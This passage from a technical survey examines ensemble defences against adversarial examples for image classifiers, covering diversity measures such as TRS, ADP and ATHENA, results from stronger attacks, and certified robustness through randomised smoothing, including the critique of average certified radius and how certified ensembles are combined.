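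The theoretical contribution of *TRS* is a pair of bounds that connect this probability to the gradients. They use a property called smoothness: a network is $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta r$. A linear loss has $\beta = 0$, and larger values allow sharper bends. For an attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$, the transfer probability is at most

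$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{(1+S)/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the members' average losses on unaltered inputs, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either of them assigns to a wrong label, $B$ is the maximum length of a gradient, and $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two members' gradients.

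Suppose the average losses are both 0.05, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3, and $\epsilon$ and $B$ are both 1. With $\beta = 0$, the bound is 10% for identical gradients and 7.7% for perpendicular gradients. With $\beta = 1$, it rises to 34% for perpendicular gradients, and for identical gradients the denominator is zero, so there is no bound. In this example, making the networks less smooth raises the bound much more than making their gradients perpendicular lowers it.

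The lower bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - S'}$, where $S'$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the members' gradients, and $C$ and $k$ depend on the attack and on each member separately. As the networks become less smooth, $C$ falls and $k$ rises, so the lower bound drops while the upper bound increases. Gradient similarity therefore predicts transfer well only between smooth networks.

These bounds show which properties matter, but they are hard to use as measurements. $S$, $S'$ and $\beta$ are extreme values over all possible inputs, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. The theorem also uses the $\ell_2$ norm, whereas most attacks in the experiments have an $\ell_\infty$ bound.

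The training method replaces the theoretical quantities with two penalties. The first is the absolute cosine similarity of the members' gradients. Taking the absolute value favours gradients at right angles over opposite ones, because members with opposite gradients would contradict each other. The second penalty is the length of the gradients at the worst point that training finds near each picture.

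### Disagreement about the wrong labels

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training needs no gradients to measure diversity, only each member's output probabilities and the correct label. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, drop the probability of the correct label from each member's output and scale the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $P$, the diversity is

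$$D = \det(P^\top P).$$

This is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members, it is one minus the square of the cosine between them.

Suppose members A and B both give "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a cat. If A gives the other 0.3 to "dog" and B gives it to "truck", $D$ is 1. If both give it to "dog", $D$ is 0, and if B splits it equally between "dog" and "truck", $D$ is 0.5. Pang and colleagues leave the correct label out of $D$ because they want the members to agree on it. They expect members with different second choices to be harder to fool with the same perturbation.

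This reasoning suits voting better than drawing a member at random, because a random draw gains nothing when members give different wrong labels. With ten classes there are only nine wrong labels, so $D$ is always zero for ensembles of ten or more members.

Because of the scaling, $D$ does not depend on the total probability each member gives to the wrong labels. If A gives "dog" a probability of 0.3 and B gives "truck" the same, $D$ is 1, and it is still 1 if both probabilities are 0.0001. Pang and colleagues prove that if training rewards only this diversity, the optimum is still for every member to give the correct label a probability of 1, as in ordinary training. They therefore also reward the entropy of the averaged output, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

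Their experiments with three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 show how much each part contributed. The figures are percentage accuracies under ten-step PGD.

| $\ell_\infty$ bound | Ordinary training | Entropy reward only | Entropy and diversity rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |

About four fifths of the gain came without the diversity reward. Diversity may still have contributed to that part of the gain, because Pang and colleagues report that the entropy reward on its own also raised $D$ well above its level in ordinary training. The experiment cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of entropy.

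On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, ADP lowered the error of the averaged ensemble from 6.78% to 6.56% but raised the error of every member. The average error of a randomised ensemble, which uses one member drawn at random, would therefore rise from 8.5% to 9.5%.

### Overlap between correct answers

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, build ensembles from many members that each transform the picture in a different way, for example by rotating, compressing or denoising it, before classifying it. They call these members weak defences. To measure diversity, they record the set $S_i$ of examples that each member labels correctly and calculate

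$$\psi = \min_i |S_i| - \Big|\bigcap_i S_i\Big|,$$

which is the number of correct answers from the weakest member minus the number of examples that all members get right. If three members correctly label 80, 70 and 60 pictures out of 100, and all three are right on 40 of them, $\psi$ is 20. The calculation needs only labels, so it works for any kind of classifier.

Meng and colleagues describe $\psi$ as always positive, but it is zero for identical members and for members that label every picture correctly. Two members that are right on opposite halves of 100 pictures score 50, while two that are each right on 95, with no errors in common, score 5. A high $\psi$ therefore requires members that make many mistakes, so it should not serve as a robustness score on its own.

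Meng and colleagues built ensembles for CIFAR-100 by drawing 2 to 14 members at random from a pool of 22, repeated this five times, and compared $\psi$ with the error of the averaged output. Larger ensembles tended to be more diverse and to make fewer errors. Under one Carlini–Wagner attack, the error of the worst ensemble fell from 50% to 26%. However, the number of pictures that every member gets right can only shrink as an ensemble grows, which pushes $\psi$ up. Size and diversity therefore increased together, and the lower error could be due to size alone. Comparing ensembles of the same size would have been more informative. Meng and colleagues call the experiment "by no means comprehensive".

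A white-box attacker could still defeat a majority vote of the 22 members. The attack picked one member at a time, added an FGSM perturbation against it and checked which others it also fooled. With the largest permitted distortion, it succeeded on 71.8% of pictures and fooled 18 members on average. Meng and colleagues stress that each such picture took 34 seconds to make and looked heavily distorted. The distortion does limit the attack, but the time is not much of an obstacle to a determined attacker.

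Earlier work had cast doubt on combining weak defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) broke three such combinations, including an ensemble of specialists and an ensemble of detectors, with attacks that used knowledge of the defence. It also found that adversarial examples often transferred between defences. ATHENA uses far more members, but their transformations may likewise fail in different ways under an ordinary attack and still share a weakness that a purpose-built attack can find.

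### What longer attacks found

Ten steps of PGD were not enough to test ADP. Pang and colleagues set each step to a tenth of the bound, so an attack that started from the unaltered picture could reach the full bound on a pixel only by moving it in the same direction at every step. Experiments in *TRS* used 50 steps and compared several ways of training for diversity on CIFAR-10, with the following percentage accuracies.

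| Training | FGSM, bound 0.02 | PGD, bound 0.01 | PGD, bound 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty and short gradients at each picture | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Pang and colleagues reported 61.7% for ADP under the same FGSM attack, close to the 58.8% here. The two ensembles were evidently similar, so the longer attack probably explains most of the fall from 48.4% to 9.0% under PGD with a bound of 0.01.

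Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used ADP as one of their case studies in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They noted that its added diversity was supposed to make minimal adversarial examples harder to find. From their attack on another defence that combines several networks, they concluded that small improvements to an attack, each worth a few percentage points, can together push an already low accuracy close to zero.

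Mahmood and colleagues chose ADP for their black-box tests because it leads to a clear prediction that attacks relying on transfer should fail if ADP reduces transfer between networks. The black-box results in *TRS* do not support this prediction at large bounds. The attacker made 18 attempts per picture, using substitute ensembles of three, five and eight networks, and needed only one to succeed. With a bound of 0.06, about twice the usual size, accuracy was below 6% for ADP, GAL and DVERGE and just over 25% for TRS.

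TRS did best in these comparisons, but its robustness is limited. The single adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD with a bound of 0.031, three times the accuracy of TRS at the smaller bound of 0.02. This comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but the gap is large. An elastic-net attack, which looks for small and sparse changes instead of staying within a fixed $\ell_\infty$ bound, reduced the accuracy of TRS to 11.7% at its weaker setting and 0.1% at its stronger one.

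### Training towards a measure

The ensemble trained only to reduce cosine similarity is the clearest example of a measure improving without a gain in robustness. It was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, but PGD broke it completely with half the bound. Training had made the members' gradients less similar only at the training pictures themselves, which helps against a single step from the picture. PGD takes several steps, so it can still find nearby points where one direction harms several members.

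Penalising long gradients only at the training images raised accuracy under PGD with a bound of 0.01 from zero to 15.7%. TRS, which searches the neighbourhood of each image for the longest gradients, reached 50.5%. This supports the theory that smoothness matters, but it also makes it hard to attribute the result to diversity, because shorter gradients make each member more robust by itself. In an ablation in *TRS*, both penalties contributed, smoothness slightly more.

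Under ADP, the members can raise the score $D$ without moving their decision boundaries, by swapping tiny probabilities among labels they would never predict. The entropy reward discourages probabilities that small, but neither it nor the reward for $D$ depends on how far the picture is from a boundary.

Adam and Speciel give two examples in which a lower, and so better, score on their gradient diversity rating need not mean a better classifier. Three copies of one adversarially trained network have a rating of 0.5, and three separately trained ordinary networks have about 0.125, yet the copies may well be more robust. In the other example, an ensemble has one member for each class, and each member always predicts its own class. All gradients are zero, so the rating is a perfect zero, and no perturbation can fool every member. With ten classes, however, a randomly drawn member would be right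 only one time in ten.

Later work on ensembles still separates gradients but adds other conditions. *LOTOS* (2024), which proposes another training method for ensembles, credits TRS with outperforming earlier methods by also limiting how fast the gradients change. Both *LOTOS* and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) present the link between aligned gradients and shared adversarial examples as a hypothesis by Kariyappa and Qureshi. That description is fair, because their experiments showed that training to separate gradients helped against transferred attacks, but not that alignment predicts robustness.

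### Choosing members and diagnosing failures

The measures are more useful for comparing candidates that nobody has trained to score well on them. ATHENA has 72 possible members for MNIST, which can form almost 14 million ensembles of five, too many to attack each one as a whole. Once a designer has recorded which members fail on which perturbed pictures, they can calculate $\psi$ for any combination by simple counting. For a randomised ensemble, the same records also give an estimate of expected accuracy, which is closer to what the designer wants to know. The designer can then test the few best combinations with ARC and other joint attacks.

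Gradient similarity is most informative when it is high. If two members have nearly the same gradients around most pictures and their boundaries are about equally far away, a perturbation that fools one needs to be only slightly longer to fool the other, so choosing between them at random adds almost no robustness. Low similarity only means the pair is worth testing further. Adam and Speciel also recommend reading their rating in context, for example by comparing ensembles with similar architectures or taking the robustness of the individual members into account.

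Records for individual images can also show why an ensemble fails. If the same perturbations usually fool two members, replacing one of them may help. If every member fails on the same few classes, changing the probability of drawing each member cannot fix the problem, and the designer needs to make the members more robust on those classes.

Pang and colleagues also used disagreement between ADP-trained members to detect adversarial inputs. They report that $D$ worked well for distinguishing 1,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 1,000 adversarial ones, whose perturbations were large enough to fool the ensemble nearly every time. A detector of this kind needs its own adaptive test, because an attacker who knows about it can look for perturbations that change the label while keeping $D$ at a normal level.

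## Certified accuracy and certified radius for smoothed classifiers

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a stated size changes the system's answer, so it gives a lower limit and requires no attack. The usual method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which builds a smoothed classifier that returns the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input.

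### From noisy copies to a radius

Most later work uses the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value and puts the noisy copies through an ordinary network, the base classifier:

1. Run a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common answer.
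2. Run many new copies, typically 100,000, and count how often that answer appears.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the answer's true probability, at a confidence level such as 99.9%.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above one half, return the answer with the certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a lower bound of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, and a bound of 0.99 gives 1.16. No perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

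The radius also depends on the number of copies, as these examples with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence show.

| Copies that give the top answer | Lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 90,000 of 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The last row is the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at this noise level, even if the classifier gives every copy the same label. Doubling the number of copies would raise this limit only to 1.99.

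The formula comes from a worst case. When an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all base classifiers that originally gave the top answer with probability $p$, the one that suffers most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move, its probability of giving that answer is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

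With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.90$, the base classifier gives the same answer on at least 75% of noisy copies after a perturbation of length 0.3. At length 0.64 this lower bound falls to 50%, so the majority answer can change. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from $p$ alone, because for any longer perturbation there is a base classifier with the same $p$ whose smoothed version changes its answer. A particular network may be robust well beyond its certified radius.

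Their full theorem gives a radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. The procedure above assumes the worst case, $p_B = 1 - p_A$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full version can certify an input even when the top answer has a probability below one half. If "cat" has 45% and no other label has more than 20%, the full version gives a radius of 0.18 with $\sigma = 0.5$, while the simple version abstains. The simple version needs only one estimated probability, which makes its confidence level easier to control.

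### Certified accuracy and the average radius

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs for which the procedure returns the correct label with a radius of at least $r$. If $\hat y_j$ is the answer for input $j$ and $R_j$ its radius, then

$$\mathrm{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, j : \hat y_j = y_j \text{ and } R_j \ge r \,\}.$$

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the $R_j$, counting $R_j$ as zero for every input that the system mislabels or abstains on. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against $r$.

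On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with noise level $\sigma = 0.25$, and 12% at a radius of 3.0 with $\sigma = 1.0$. More noise makes larger radii possible but makes the images harder to recognise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% between these two settings.

An average can hide how the radii are distributed. Consider two systems with $\sigma = 0.5$. The first has a lower bound of 0.90 on every image. The second classifies all 100,000 samples correctly for each of 40% of the images and certifies nothing on the rest.

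| System | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 0.90 on every image | 100% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Unanimous on 40% of images | 40% | 40% | 0.76 |

The second system has the higher ACR although it offers no guarantee on most images. This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises steeply near 1, so a small increase in an already high probability adds a lot to the radius.

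### The case against the average radius

In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024; final version in the ICML 2025 proceedings) argue that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They prove that a classifier that gives every input the same label can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies of each input, because its predictions are always unanimous and are correct for one class.

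The number of copies can also change which of two systems looks better. For two equally common classes, Sun and colleagues compare this trivial classifier with one that is right on 90% of noisy copies of every input. With $\sigma = 1$ and 50 copies, the trivial classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies its ACR is slightly lower, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 against 0.909. At the usual 100,000 copies it is much higher, about 1.91 against 1.26.

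They also found that seven of 13 conference papers on smoothing from 2020 to 2024 claimed the best results based on average certified radius (ACR) without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Compared with plain training on noisy images, the newer training methods made networks more accurate on easy images and less accurate on hard ones.

To test whether neglecting hard images could explain the rising scores, Sun and colleagues made three changes to plain noise training. They discarded images that the network usually got wrong under noise, showed it the easiest remaining images more often, and replaced random noise with noise of the same length that was more likely to fool it. These networks had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet, their gain in ACR over plain training was 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain. These are the CIFAR-10 results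 with $\sigma = 1.0$.

| Training | ACR | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| With the three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

ACR rose by 58% while the share of images that the system classified correctly without an attack fell by more than nine percentage points. That is a strong argument against ranking systems by ACR alone, but the new training methods still have some value. Sun and colleagues say that the field made progress, since accuracy at large radii improved. They also tested each change separately, and the results suggest that discarding hard images need not lower accuracy at radius zero by much. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that change alone gave 68.4% accuracy at radius zero, compared with 68.7% for plain training, and raised accuracy at every larger radius.

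Few users need the average certified radius (ACR), although it is defensible as a measure of how far, on average, an attacker must move an image before the guarantee no longer holds. Users with a particular perturbation limit in mind can read the certified accuracy at that limit directly.

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius. These accuracies may come from different systems, so a curve made from them describes what a training method can achieve rather than how any one classifier performs. If the number of noisy copies may vary, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of $p_A$ over the test images instead. One system is better than another for any number of copies if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with $p_A$ above that threshold.

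### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the majority answer over infinitely many noisy copies, which a deployed system can only estimate. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure that abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and make the system abstain often. A smaller radius avoids this. To guarantee that at least 70% of noisy copies still get the right answer, one can use

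$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \Phi^{-1}(0.7)\right),$$

which for $\sigma = 0.5$ and a bound of 0.99 is 0.90 instead of 1.16.

A system that adds noise once and returns that single answer gets much less protection. For the same image and a perturbation of length 1.0, the majority answer is certified, but the worst-case formula guarantees only a 63% chance that one noisy copy is classified correctly. An attacker with ten tries could then succeed 99% of the time. Averaging this guaranteed chance over the test images still gives a certified lower bound on expected robust accuracy, which measures robustness to a single try. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) takes a related approach to randomised classifiers, bounding the gap between their ordinary error and their error under attack by how much a perturbation can change the distribution of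 answers.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, 10,000 test images would produce up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their figures approximate certified accuracies, although they found that correcting for these errors made a negligible difference.

The guarantee depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each by $8/255$ has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. If every value changes, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about $2.3/255$ in each. Certified accuracies at 0.5 therefore cannot be compared with the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at $8/255$ in earlier sections. Other norms need their own proofs, such as those in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) for the $\ell_0$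 norm, which counts how many input values change.

### Smoothing an ensemble

Cohen et al.'s theorem holds for any base classifier, deterministic or random, so the base can be an ensemble. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the proof for a weighted average of the members' outputs, where the radius formula is the same as for a single network.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why averaging makes the radius larger. Noise makes each member's margin, the lead of the top label over another, fluctuate from copy to copy. If the fluctuations of any two members have a correlation of $\zeta$, averaging $k$ members multiplies their variance by

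$$\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k}.$$

For $\zeta = 0.5$, an ensemble of ten has 0.55 times the margin variance of a single model, and an ensemble of fifty has 0.51 times, so most of the reduction comes from the first ten members. When the margin varies less, more noisy copies of the input get the top class, which raises $p_A$ and the certified radius.

In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.5$, ensembling ten ResNet-110s trained with noise alone raised the average certified radius (ACR) by 21%. It also raised certified accuracy at every radius, for example from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1.0, so the gain does not depend on using ACR as the metric. When the networks had also trained on adversarial perturbations, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose only from 37.2% to 38.8%, a small difference for 500 images.

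Running ten networks on 100,000 noisy copies of an image takes a million evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduce this number by testing in stages and stopping once the target radius is either certified or out of reach. They also skip the remaining networks when the first five agree. Together, these changes made certification 67 times faster for a radius of 0.25.

A randomised ensemble can also serve as the base if the system sends each noisy copy to a newly drawn member. This takes no more computation than smoothing one network, but the top answer's probability is the weighted average of the probabilities the members give it. If two equally likely members give it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, the ensemble gives it 0.795, and the ensemble's simple radius with $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.41, compared with 1.16 for the first member alone. Under the simple formula, random draws therefore can't give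 an image a larger radius than the best member does, but averaging the members' outputs can.

Under the two-probability formula, an ensemble can have a positive radius even when none of its members does, if the members make different mistakes. For example, if one of two members splits its answers equally between "cat" and "dog" and the other between "cat" and "truck", neither has a positive radius alone. Together they answer "cat" half the time and each wrong label a quarter of the time, which gives a radius of 0.17.

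*CEAR*, by Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), is a method for certifying an ensemble as a whole. It trains each member with a different amount of noise to reduce transfer between members, gives members with higher certified accuracy more weight in the average, and smooths the result. Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy on average than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For small radii, they recommend a different voting rule, the geometric median of the members' outputs. The two rules define different classifiers, so the best figures from both do not describe a single system.

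### Combining certified members

A designer may instead certify each member separately and combine the results, which is easy for a weighted vote. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) takes the largest radius at which members with more than half the total weight are still certified. If three equally weighted members all predict "cat" with radii of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the vote has a radius of 0.5, because two of the three predictions cannot change within that distance.

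This kind of guarantee does not require noise. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chooses the weights of a deterministic ensemble to increase a provable lower bound on its margin.

Some plausible ways of combining certified classifiers produce invalid certificates. One is a cascade, which runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first certified prediction. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) show how this fails. At some input, the first member predicts "dog" without a certificate and the second predicts "cat" with one, so the cascade returns a certified "cat". A small perturbation can move the input to a point where the first member's "dog" is certified, and the cascade then returns "dog". Both members' certificates are valid because neither member changed its prediction, but the perturbation changed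 which member the cascade used.

Mangal and colleagues attacked published cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the inputs that the cascades had correctly labelled and certified. One cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% was 11% accurate under attack.

SWEEN, a 2020 method, averages an ensemble of smoothed models. Horváth and colleagues point out that it does not account for sampling uncertainty, so it gives no high-confidence certificate for an individual input.

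A classifier that draws one of its members at random, without adding noise, also has a certificate if its members do. Within a distance $\epsilon$ of an input, it is correct with probability at least the sum of the draw probabilities of the members that are correct and certified at $\epsilon$. Averaged over the test inputs, this lower bound is the average of the members' certified accuracies weighted by their draw probabilities, so it cannot exceed the best member's certified accuracy. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the draw, so it cannot be used to show any benefit from keeping the draw secret.

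Proving such a benefit requires showing that no permitted perturbation fools too many members at once. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) addresses this problem. Its attacker chooses at random between perturbations, and the score is the expected loss of the classifier that does best against that mixture. By the minimax theorem, a proven upper bound on this loss also bounds the error of an optimally randomised ensemble. The paper proves that only a bounded number of perturbations needs to be considered, but also that the problem is NP-hard. It uses exact solvers, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues noted that exact methods had not been shown to work even for single networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

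### Recent results

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, vary the noise level between images. One smoothed classifier sets $\sigma$ for the image, and a second classifies the image with that much noise. The first classifier has its own certified radius, within which $\sigma$ cannot change, and the final radius is the smaller of this and the second classifier's radius. The first classifier can also select among several smoothed networks, each suited to a different noise level. The resulting certificate for the ensemble is valid and avoids the cascade's mistake, because no perturbation within the radius can change which network is used.

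The table gives their certified accuracies in per cent, computed with 10,000 noisy copies per image, which a diffusion model denoises before classification. The fixed-noise rows use existing networks, while the variable-noise system uses a classifier fine-tuned for the task.

| Dataset and noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
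| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, variable | 70.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, $\sigma = 1.0$ | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet, variable | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The ImageNet results are well above those of Cohen and colleagues, whose best certified accuracies were 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Much of the improvement comes from the large pretrained networks now available for removing noise and classifying images.

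Variable noise gives one system reasonable accuracy at both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level does. But fixed noise is usually better for someone who knows the relevant radius in advance. On ImageNet, at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed levels does better than the variable system. On CIFAR-10, the variable system leads only at radii 1.5 and 2.0, and the networks trained to expose the weakness of ACR do much better than it at both, with 29.0% at 1.5 and 20.6% at 2.0.
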